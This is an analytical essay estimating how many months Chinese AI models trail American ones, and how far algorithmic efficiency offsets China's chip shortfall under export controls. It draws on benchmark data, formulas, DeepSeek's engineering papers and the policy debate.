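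Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes this kind of tuning as standard across much of the industry, not just among Chinese developers, and says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. It also suggests that Z.ai cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because those scores directly affect its share price. Tuning shortens the measured lag only to the extent that followers do more of it than leaders. Epoch AI thinks they probably do, since open-weight models tend to perform worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and it warns that its four-month figure may be too low.

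Old benchmarks can also make a follower look closer than it is. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 almost matched GPT-4o on a measure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models, which called for harder tests. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was almost 10 points behind OpenAI's o1, released nine days earlier.

### Percentage gaps

Some widely reported figures give the gap in score as a percentage. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind American ones on leading benchmarks in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5, released that month, was about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2 on an average of benchmark tasks.

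The percentage-point gap between two models tends to shrink as both approach a benchmark's maximum score. If the leader goes from 80% to 98% and the follower from 70% to 95%, the gap falls from 10 points to 3. But the follower's mistakes rise from 1.5 times the leader's to 2.5 times.

Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for March 2026 comes from user votes on Arena, where, as in chess, only the difference between two ratings matters. If the leading American model had a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and users would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but raise the gap to 8%, so the percentage has little meaning. Users' only slight preference for the best American model is more informative, but it reflects what people like in ordinary conversations and is weak evidence of performance on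 difficult technical work.

Neither percentage can be converted to months without knowing how quickly the leader's score was rising on the same test.

### Release dates and unreleased models

All of these estimates count from release dates, because developers rarely disclose when they finished a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026, but its employees had been able to use a version since 24 February. Counting from April instead of February shortens any follower's measured lag behind that model by six weeks.

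Comparing release dates can misstate the gap between developers if some wait longer than others to release finished models. Interconnects argues that Z.ai probably releases models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and considers this the main reason Chinese developers appear to keep up. These estimates are informed guesswork. Z.ai's practice may also be changing, since it gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and planned to publish the model's weights only after safety evaluations.

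Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches an American one five months after the American release. If the American company finished its model two months before releasing it, and the Chinese company released its model a week after finishing it, the two models were finished almost seven months apart.

The comparison leaves out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their strongest models, for safety or commercial reasons. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but the leading American companies probably hold back more, since they test for longer and have more compute for internal projects.

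Release dates are right for a business choosing a model, since it can only buy what is on the market. Completion dates would be better for estimating how far efficiency makes up for missing chips, because they show what a developer could build and when.

### Unequal token budgets

A reasoning model's score also depends on how much it can write before answering. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the length of hacking tasks that models complete half the time, defining length as the time human experts take. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

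The same study found that the length of these tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take ten months. A fivefold increase in the token budget was therefore worth more than the lag of open-weight models, which the study also estimated at about 5.7 months.

No single budget is fair to every model. Chinese models often use many more tokens than their rivals, and the Hindustan Times cites a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many as an OpenAI model to get much the same result. A tight limit on tokens would cut such a model off before it finished. With no limit, it might match its rival's score, but only with far more tokens. A limit in dollars would favour models with low prices per token, including many Chinese ones, whatever the reason for those prices.

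Testers who publish scores at several budgets avoid part of this problem. Even then, a lag measures only what one copy of a model can do. As scaling01 points out, it doesn't account for how many copies each country has enough chips to run.

### A range for the lag

The table compares the main estimates in months. Those for a single model refer to its release.

| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Lag |
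|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| scaling01 | American models and Kimi K3, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | American models and Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Ihle, in Hindustan Times | American and Chinese models, public tests | Before June 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
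| Ihle, in Hindustan Times | American and Chinese models, private tests | Before June 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Closed models and GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Closed models and GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek's own estimate falls within the same range. Its technical report on V4, released in April 2026, put the model three to six months behind the frontier, according to aicentral's *A week of new models*.

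For general capability in mid-2026, it seems reasonable to estimate that followers trail leaders by five to ten months, measured by release date. The lower end comes from public benchmarks and the upper end from private ones. Measuring by completion date instead would probably add a month or more.

Evidence on whether the lag has been shrinking is mixed. AISI found a clear decline in the lag in cybersecurity, and Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap in scores had narrowed. But Epoch AI's figure for the lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four, and Ihle concluded after seeing GLM-5.2's results that the American lead was holding steady. Different ways of measuring the lag can give results several months apart, so only a series that uses the same tests and the same rule throughout can show a trend.

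### Forecasts of a longer lag

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The forecast starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and assumes that tighter protection against distillation will slow Chinese developers further. The article names no forecaster and gives no calculation.

It does point to a wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models do somewhat worse on the benchmarks it added, so the scores can't be compared directly with those from the summer.

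A nine-month lag is still plausible, because slower releases alone would cause it. A model that is five months behind when it comes out will be nine months behind if its developer takes another four months to replace it. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

Other forecasts concern the forward-looking lag, the time a follower will take to reach the leader's current level. By extending the trend in Chinese ECI scores, scaling01 estimated in July 2026 that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its release, around 7 March 2027. The 90% range was about nine to 14 months. The backward-looking lag for the same period was only five or six months, so an estimate of one lag cannot be used to check a forecast of the other.

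The choice of index matters even more for forecasts than for current estimates. Extending the trends on the Artificial Analysis index put Chinese models ahead of American ones in late 2027, but Chinese models never caught up when the ECI trends were extended. Both projections assume past trends continue and predate the November 2026 American restrictions on remote access.

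## Converting efficiency gains into an offset

Estimates of the chip shortfall are ratios, while estimates of the lag are in months. Analysts have to express both in effective compute to find how far efficiency gains offset the shortfall.

### The offset formula

Write effective compute as E = A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is physical compute. For a leader (L) and a follower (F), the gap is

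E_L / E_F = (A_L / A_F) × (C_L / C_F)

If a newly published method doubles both A_L and A_F, their ratio stays the same. Progress that both developers share therefore cancels out, however fast it is.

To narrow the gap, the follower needs better algorithms than the leader. The offset is the share of the compute gap that this advantage makes up, measured in logarithms:

offset = ln(A_F / A_L) / ln(C_L / C_F)

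Logarithms are appropriate because efficiency gains multiply. Two efficiency advantages of 3.16x would together cancel a tenfold compute gap, so each counts as a 50% offset. The offset is zero if the two developers' algorithms are equally efficient, and negative if the leader's are more efficient. Mertens and colleagues' very uncertain estimate that OpenAI is 4.6x as efficient as DeepSeek would mean an offset of −66% for a tenfold compute gap.

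Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to become more efficient. The developer can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than its rivals, which raises A_F above A_L. It can copy their innovations, but copying alone brings A_F up to A_L at most, so the offset is at best zero. It can also train on text that their models generate, which raises A_F in the formula because C_F leaves out the compute that went into the rivals' models.

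Much of a follower's efficiency comes from shared methods. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. He warns that this share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

### Access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training in two steps. A developer buys compute at the current price of hardware, then uses algorithms to turn that compute into performance. Export controls make the first step more expensive. An improvement in either step has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less, and a performance effect, because a given budget buys better performance.

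Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which implies that the cost of reaching that performance fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year (the access effect). But by 2023 OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, so it had a much larger budget as well as better methods.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Large investors reach each new capability first, and smaller ones reach it later. Pilz and colleagues then relax both assumptions. Large investors have historically increased their spending faster than others, and they keep some of their algorithms secret, so their lead can grow even as older capabilities spread. If two developers' algorithms both improve 3x a year, but the leader's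 compute grows 5x and the follower's only 3x, the follower falls another 2.3 months behind each year.

### Time to reach a fixed capability

In the absolute form of the offset claim, what the leader does is irrelevant. If a capability takes ten times the compute that the follower has, and the follower's compute stays fixed, the wait in years is

t = ln 10 / ln g

where g is the annual factor by which efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports estimates of g from 3x to 60x.

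| Annual factor g | What it measures | Wait for a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | Pre-training, from experiments with old and new methods | 37 months |
| 3x | Usual baseline for pre-training | 25 months |
| 6x | Combined benchmark score | 15 months |
| 16x | Catch-up, median | 10 months |
| 60x | Catch-up, highest figure | 7 months |

Catch-up rates matter here if someone has already built the capability, but they are the most disputed rates. One commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* thinks 60× is too high but the usual 3× is too low for catch-up.

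Emberson and Roodman's 13x doesn't belong in the formula, where it would give a wait of 11 months. It is a price trend, so it includes the effects of lower margins and better chips, and the formula already counts better chips in C. It also describes the cost of running models, not of training them.

*Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) suggests that within a few years, better algorithms could take China to the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP without advanced chips. That was the reporting threshold in the American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and is about 30 times the compute DeepSeek used for V3. The formula roughly supports this estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a developer with V3's compute would reach the equivalent of the threshold in just over three years. At 2.1x a year, it would take about four and a half years.

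However, few developers' compute stays fixed. If the follower also doubles its compute every year, its effective compute grows 6x a year instead of 3x, and it makes up a tenfold shortfall in 15 months instead of 25.

### Inferring the offset from the lag

For the relative claim we need A_F / A_L, which nobody can observe directly, but we can infer it from the lag. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year and the follower is τ years behind, the follower now has the effective compute that the leader had τ years ago. The gap in effective compute is G^τ, so the share of the compute gap that something has made up is

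1 − τ × ln G / ln(C_L / C_F)

Suppose the leader's physical compute grows 5x a year and its efficiency 3x, so its effective compute grows 15x a year (G = 15). A six-month lag then equals a 3.9x gap in effective compute. If the gap in physical compute is tenfold, something has offset 41% of it on a log scale. If G is 30, the offset falls to 26%, because the same lag equals a larger gap (5.5x) when the leader grows faster.

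An analysis by the Institute for Progress gives a similar result. Heffernan reports that the institute found a 16-fold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, but the estimated lead is only about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation. Gaining 13 months from a 16-fold advantage implies that the leader's effective compute grows about 13x a year, which matches Emberson and Roodman's price trend only by coincidence.

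The share is therefore a residual, and it equals the offset from efficiency only if nothing else helped the follower and the compute figures are right. If the follower benefited from distillation or stolen weights, the residual is an upper limit on efficiency's contribution. The residual is also too high if the follower had uncounted chips. For example, if rented chips reduced the true gap from 10x to 5x, the residual would fall from 41% to 16%. But if the leader had more compute than analysts think, or the follower lost time to poor software, the efficiency advantage could be larger than the residual.

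### Which input matters most

The table shows the residual for the published ranges of the compute gap and the lag, with G at 15.

| Compute gap | Lag of 5 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 30% | 2% | −40% |
| 10x | 51% | 31% | 2% |
| 16x | 59% | 43% | 19% |

A negative residual means the follower is further behind than its compute shortage would explain. With a fivefold compute gap and a ten-month lag, for example, its algorithms would be about half as efficient as the leader's.

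From the middle of the table, changing the lag from five to ten months moves the residual by 49 percentage points, and changing the compute gap from 5x to 16x moves it by 41. The leader's rate of efficiency progress matters about as much, because it sets how large a gap each month of lag represents. With compute growing 5x a year, an efficiency rate of 2x gives a residual of 42%, and a rate of 10x gives 1%. At 50x, the top of the 80% interval in Epoch AI's guess for all training, the residual would be −40%.

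Shared progress cancels out of the offset itself, but an estimate based on the lag depends heavily on how fast that progress is. If we accept the whole 80% interval, the rate of progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Tadepalli found something similar in a model of whether AI research could accelerate itself, where knowing the efficiency rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

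For a G of about 15, a residual of about a third is a fair central estimate, but the evidence is also compatible with zero or with 60%.

### Converting lost chips to months

The same method can convert lost compute into a delay. If the controls cut Chinese developers' compute by a factor k, and their effective compute grows by a factor G a year, the delay is ln k / ln G years. If k is between 1.3 and 3, as estimated for the end of 2025, and G is 15, the controls delay them by between one and five months. This assumes the shortage didn't slow their research.

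ChinaTalk measures the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips as a delay in physical compute. It estimates that every additional ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops will set back China's compute for training frontier models by a little more than a month as of the end of 2028. Uncertainty about how much of the rented compute the rule will stop accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

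A delay in compute is longer than the resulting delay in capability. Suppose a country loses a third of its compute, its compute stock grows 2.5x a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. The country would need 5.3 months to regain the lost compute but only 2.4 months to regain the lost effective compute. ChinaTalk also predicts that the capability gap will be narrower than the compute gap, because followers can learn from leaders, distil their models or steal their weights.

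Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports the controls, has said that stopping both distillation and evasion of the controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With G at 15, a 12-month lead requires a 15-fold gap in effective compute, which is close to the estimated gap in training compute. A 24-month lead requires a 225-fold gap, which the United States could reach only if its compute advantage grew enormously or its developers' algorithms became much better than China's.

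### Gains that depend on scale

The formula treats A and C as independent, but some methods, such as the transformer, save proportionally more compute at larger scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call these innovations compute-dependent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* notes that in small tests, some of them helped little or even hurt performance.

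Shared efficiency gains don't cancel out when their size depends on scale. Suppose the leader and the follower both adopt a method that triples efficiency at the leader's scale but has no effect at the follower's smaller scale. A tenfold gap in physical compute then becomes a 30-fold gap in effective compute, and the offset falls from zero to −48%.

A follower that can run only small tests may also fail to discover such methods. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulation or limits on chip supply could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially. That is plausible, but their evidence covers innovations only up to 2023.

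### Experiments and reinforcement learning

Developers divide their compute between experiments, final training runs and serving customers, so C is different for each purpose. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10:

| Use | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 60 | 3 | 20x |
| Final training run | 10 | 4 | 2.5x |
| Serving customers | 30 | 3 | 10x |
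| Total | 100 | 10 | 10x |

With a six-month lag and G at 15, the residual is 41% using the total gap of 10x and −48% using the final-run gap of 2.5x. Neither figure is simply correct, because the final-run gap omits the earlier experiments that the follower's model also depends on, and the total gap includes chips that only serve customers, which contribute little to the model.

National totals cannot replace these figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. That share of the world total, about 20 million H100 equivalents, is 2 to 3 million, more than the estimated 1.9 million in all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training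 and inference. To calculate an offset, we would need the same breakdown for a Chinese developer.

A shortage of compute for experiments can also slow future efficiency gains. If the follower's algorithms improve 2.5x a year and the leader's improve 3x, the leader gains a 1.44x advantage in efficiency over two years. That adds 16% to a tenfold gap on a log scale. Hampton describes a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those behind OpenAI's video generator Sora in 2024 but lacked the compute to apply them to clips longer than a few seconds. Barnett notes that researchers could adapt to tight limits by stopping unpromising experiments earlier or looking for methods that take less compute to develop.

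Reinforcement learning worsens the shortage because it adds so much inference to training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth up to ten times the compute in pre-training, but with substantially higher inference costs. A follower can copy the method but still needs chips to run inference during training and then to serve the longer answers. A shortage of inference compute therefore directly hinders the development of reasoning models as well as their spread, whereas Hampton argued in January 2025 that it hinders a model's spread without directly hindering its development.

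### How many users and agents the chips can serve

Two countries with equally good models can still differ greatly in how much they can use them. DeepSeek reported that each of its H800 chips generated about 1,850 output tokens a second. If an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task on its own) writes 50 tokens a second, one chip can run 37 agents at once, ignoring the computation needed to process the text they read. A follower with 100,000 of these chips could run 3.7 million agents, and a leader with a million could run 37 million.

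Shared efficiency gains cancel out here too. If better software triples the output of every chip, the follower can run 11 million agents and the leader 111 million. The offset formula still applies, but A now stands for inference efficiency and C for the chips available for inference. A follower whose model generates twice as many tokens per task needs twice as many chips for the same work, so its offset is negative even if its token prices are low.

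Distillation and stolen weights can narrow the capability gap, but they don't supply the chips to run a model for many users. ChinaTalk points out that the threshold in the November 2026 rule is low enough to cover large inference deployments. At DeepSeek's speeds, the roughly 750 H100s permitted could run about 28,000 agents.

Scarcity also forces companies to choose between serving customers and developing the next model. Tencent's president has admitted that training of its Hunyuan models will slow down, Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports. According to the article, the outlook is much worse for smaller companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money.

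Having many agents matters most for work that can run in parallel, such as searching software for vulnerabilities or running research experiments, and less when one answer is enough. A government could therefore have enough chips for a few sensitive uses while its companies lacked the capacity to serve a mass market.

### Diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a very large advantage in compute will eventually make little difference. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and relate it to effective compute with a published scaling law:

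loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part above 1.7 by 30%, so each increase brings a smaller improvement than the last.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6x as much each year. For both developers, hardware improves 1.4x a year and algorithms improve 2.8x. By their equation, the gap between the two models' losses peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, when the second developer is spending about 70 times as much as the first. After ten years it is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09.

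The same happens with a constant tenfold gap. When the leader has 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, the difference in loss is 0.061. After about 20 months of growth at 15x a year, the leader has 10²⁷ FLOP and the difference is 0.030. Diminishing returns shrink the difference in loss, but the follower stays ten months behind throughout, so the offset stays at zero.

Gundlach and colleagues expect even faster convergence for someone who only wants to run models on a fixed budget. They assume inference gets 9x cheaper a year, based on Epoch AI's price data. Their evidence is mixed. Cheap models have been catching up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, but when the researchers used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. A policy brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) repeats the forecast of convergence.

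A small difference in loss can matter a great deal. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%. If the task takes 100 steps and allows no mistakes, the first model succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. Gundlach and colleagues similarly find, in their model, that large developers keep their advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. They are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach skills beyond imitating human text, or for contests, where a slight edge can decide who wins. Pilz and colleagues also expect small advantages to bring large rewards in areas such as trading and law.

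The best models are getting more expensive to run, and developers keep finding harder problems on which extra inference helps. This is another reason to doubt that convergence on familiar tasks will end the leaders' advantage. Ho and colleagues modelled ECI scores as rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If the frontier gains 14 points a year and effective compute grows 15x a year, a tenfold gap in compute is worth about 12 points at any budget. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

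## Whether efficiency, or something else, closed the gap

Chinese models trail American ones by less time than the compute gap would suggest. By the calculation above, something offset about a third of the compute gap on a log scale, although the evidence is also compatible with no offset. Critics of the controls often attribute the shorter lag to efficiency, and some say the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to innovate.

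Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion article from August 2025, makes the strongest form of this argument. It claims that Z.ai's success under American sanctions proves the restrictions are counterproductive, and notes that the company's GLM-4.5 model runs on only eight H20 chips. But eight H20s have about the arithmetic speed of one H100, so the figure must refer to running the finished model, not training it.

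### What the backfire claim requires

The claim that the controls backfired depends on four premises:

- Restricted developers became more efficient.
- They improved more than developers who could buy all the chips they wanted.
- The controls caused the extra improvement.
- The extra improvement outweighed the lost compute.

The last premise is hard to meet. If the controls cut a developer's compute by a factor of k and make its algorithms i times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, its effective compute changes by a factor of i / k. The controls backfire only if i is larger than k. At the end of 2025, k was probably between 1.3 and 3. If k was 2 and scarcity made algorithms 1.4 times as efficient, the developer would have recovered about half of its loss on a log scale, but would still have only 70% of the effective compute it would have had without the controls.

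Chinese developers have become more efficient. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 when working with a million tokens of text, and a tenth as much memory to store that text. The savings are smaller on short texts.

There is little evidence that Chinese developers improved faster than American ones. Mertens and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either country, and the only American models that DeepSeek's V3 clearly beat were the open-weight ones available at the time. American companies can also use what DeepSeek publishes. In its early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group expected them to respond by building more powerful models rather than buying fewer chips.

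In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a Chinese response to four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. They counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied projects related to language models in the weeks around each decision. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The number of Chinese papers on topics such as model compression and efficient inference also rose relative to the American number after October 2022.

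Neither result measures how efficient anyone's models were. Copying a project shows interest in it, and China published more AI research of every kind, which would by itself raise the number of papers on efficiency. Jin and colleagues also inferred each developer's country from the time of day and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China. Their baseline is the week before each decision, which for the controls of 7 October 2022 was a national holiday in China. DeepSeek-V3 was released in the weeks after the December 2024 decision. The researchers also looked at projects unrelated to language models, which helps account for the holiday but not for the release of V3.

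### Which of DeepSeek's methods answered the controls

DeepSeek's engineers have explained many of their design choices, so we can check which ones responded to a restriction. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 is slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, and that the links between the eight chips in a server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

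The clearest response to the slower links was to train without tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips and so requires them to exchange results at every layer.

Other choices are harder to attribute. V3 is a mixture of experts: each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In V3, each token goes to eight of 256 experts. The 256 are spread over eight servers, and the network between servers is much slower than the links inside them. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token that might have needed eight transfers between servers now needs at most four, and the links inside each server carry it to the chosen experts.

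Zhao and colleagues present this limit as designed for the H800, but it would be useful on an H100 too. The links inside an H800 server are about four times as fast as the network between servers. In an H100 server they would be about nine times as fast, so there would be even more reason to keep traffic inside the server.

DeepSeek also developed a schedule called DualPipe, which lets chips calculate while data are in transit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication would otherwise take about as long as calculation, so overlapping the two completely could nearly double training speed. Managing the communication still occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip.

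| Design choice in V3 | What it saves | Connection to the H800's limits |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Traffic inside a server | Direct |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Partial: H100 clusters also have to wait for the network |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Partial: it would also help on H100s |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Calculation time and memory | None specific: the H800 matched the H100 at this |
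| Compressed attention memory | Memory when the model runs | None specific: DeepSeek had already used it in V2 |
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | None specific: other developers used it too |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Training data and time per answer | None: DeepSeek adapted it from published work |

The measures most closely tied to the H800 reduce waiting time, not the number of operations. They recover performance that would otherwise be lost to slow links, which at best puts DeepSeek level with a company that has H100s. The largest reduction in operations came from the mixture of experts. Training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

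The controls may still have encouraged such savings by limiting how many chips DeepSeek had. Zhao and colleagues report that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000, about an eighth of that capacity.

However, DeepSeek was already economising before the controls existed. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cluster of 10,000 A100 chips that the company built in 2021. The engineers chose a cheaper version of the chip and wrote their own software to make up for its slower connections. Each chip was about 83% as fast as in Nvidia's standard system, but the cluster cost half as much as one built from those systems. The paper also dates the industry's wider shift to mixtures of experts to GPT-4, which came from a company with no shortage of chips.

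V4 no longer limits how many servers each token can be sent to, which suggests that the limit was a workaround with drawbacks. V4 also uses Muon, a training method that other researchers had published. DeepSeek's papers therefore support a modest version of the backfire claim, in which the controls changed how the company organised training and may have strengthened an existing habit of frugality. We cannot tell from the papers what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

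### Distillation

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves the developer much of the effort of creating worked examples. It is a normal technique within a single company. DeepSeek used it to give V3 some of the reasoning skills of its R1 models. To make V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one. Distillation is controversial when a developer uses a rival's model without permission.

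Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to Lin, OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

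Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. But a person familiar with the company told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its development, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Both accounts could be true, because a new architecture can improve a model that is also trained on a rival model's answers.

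Outsiders can't check the accusations, since only the accusers have the records, and both compete with the companies they accuse. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions some evidence from elsewhere, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and job advertisements. Reuters concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models.

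The number of exchanges does not measure how much distillation helped. At 2,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges would contain 400 billion tokens, shared among several companies. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, so even all 400 billion would equal only about 1% of that model's pre-training data. Distillation is more valuable in post-training, where good examples matter more than quantity. Post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3.

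### Extra chips and borrowed ideas

Restricted developers have had more chips than the controls suggest. The H800s used to train V3 were legal when Nvidia sold them, and rented and smuggled chips together made up nearly half of China's estimated compute in 2026. If effective compute grows 15x a year, that extra compute is equivalent to almost three months of growth. Anyone who counts only legal imports and Chinese chips will mistakenly attribute those months to efficiency.

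Chinese labs can also draw on ideas from abroad. OpenAI released its first reasoning model four months before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek knew that the approach worked and that longer reasoning improved the answers. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* notes that Moonshot's founder had worked at Google and Meta. Knowledge can move with people in this way, but one career doesn't show how much of the gap it closed.

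Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese open models at similar rates. Copying published methods can at best bring the offset to zero, so if the offset is positive, copying cannot fully explain it.

### The policy disagreement

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint for AI. It cites weak enforcement, smuggling and better algorithms, and it attributes DeepSeek's low prices and strong performance to memory management and synthetic data. The British think tank would keep the controls and add other measures, including limits on large training runs, restrictions on how people can query models, and identity checks for cloud customers.

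The efficiency argument works well against the idea that a chip ban can permanently deny China a particular capability. But companies that pay smugglers a markup for advanced chips evidently haven't found algorithms that replace them. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

The Cipher Brief presents the backfire claim but also quotes two analysts who think compute still limits progress at the frontier. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, says that efficiency and compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier — you need both". James Sanders of CNAS expects China to remain a fast follower because advancing the frontier takes ever more compute, while reaching any given level of capability takes less and less. Lennart Heim's comparison of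 chips to production lines leads to a similar conclusion, since a company with few chips can build a flagship model but cannot serve as large a market.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute also thinks compute is probably the decisive factor. He estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. His estimate compares individual chips, so it leaves out the American chips that Chinese developers rent or smuggle.

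The lag did not clearly lengthen, which needs explaining if compute is decisive. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that American officials expected the controls to have more effect as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread, and that Blackwell would dominate outside China by 2026. Yet Chinese models were still only five to ten months behind in mid-2026. Remote access to Blackwell chips is a plausible reason. If so, the lag should grow once the November 2026 rule takes full effect.

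Chris Miller, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, judged in July 2025 that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. He thought the controls might have made the models harder to deploy, and Mint reported that summer that users of Kimi K2 were complaining about its speed. Mint also suggests that companies short of chips release their models' weights partly so that foreign hosts can serve users the companies can't serve themselves.

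The Cipher Brief makes a separate backfire claim about hardware, that the controls pushed China to build an AI industry that no longer depends on the West. The Asia Society replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014 and that the controls forced its companies to use inferior products at a critical time. It says the most advanced manufacturing process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC costs 40% to 50% more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Both claims could be right over different periods, but developments in Chinese chipmaking are not evidence that the controls improved Chinese algorithms.

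### The autumn of 2026

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese developers seem to have expected that losing rented chips would hurt them, which suggests that efficiency had not made up for the chips they lacked.

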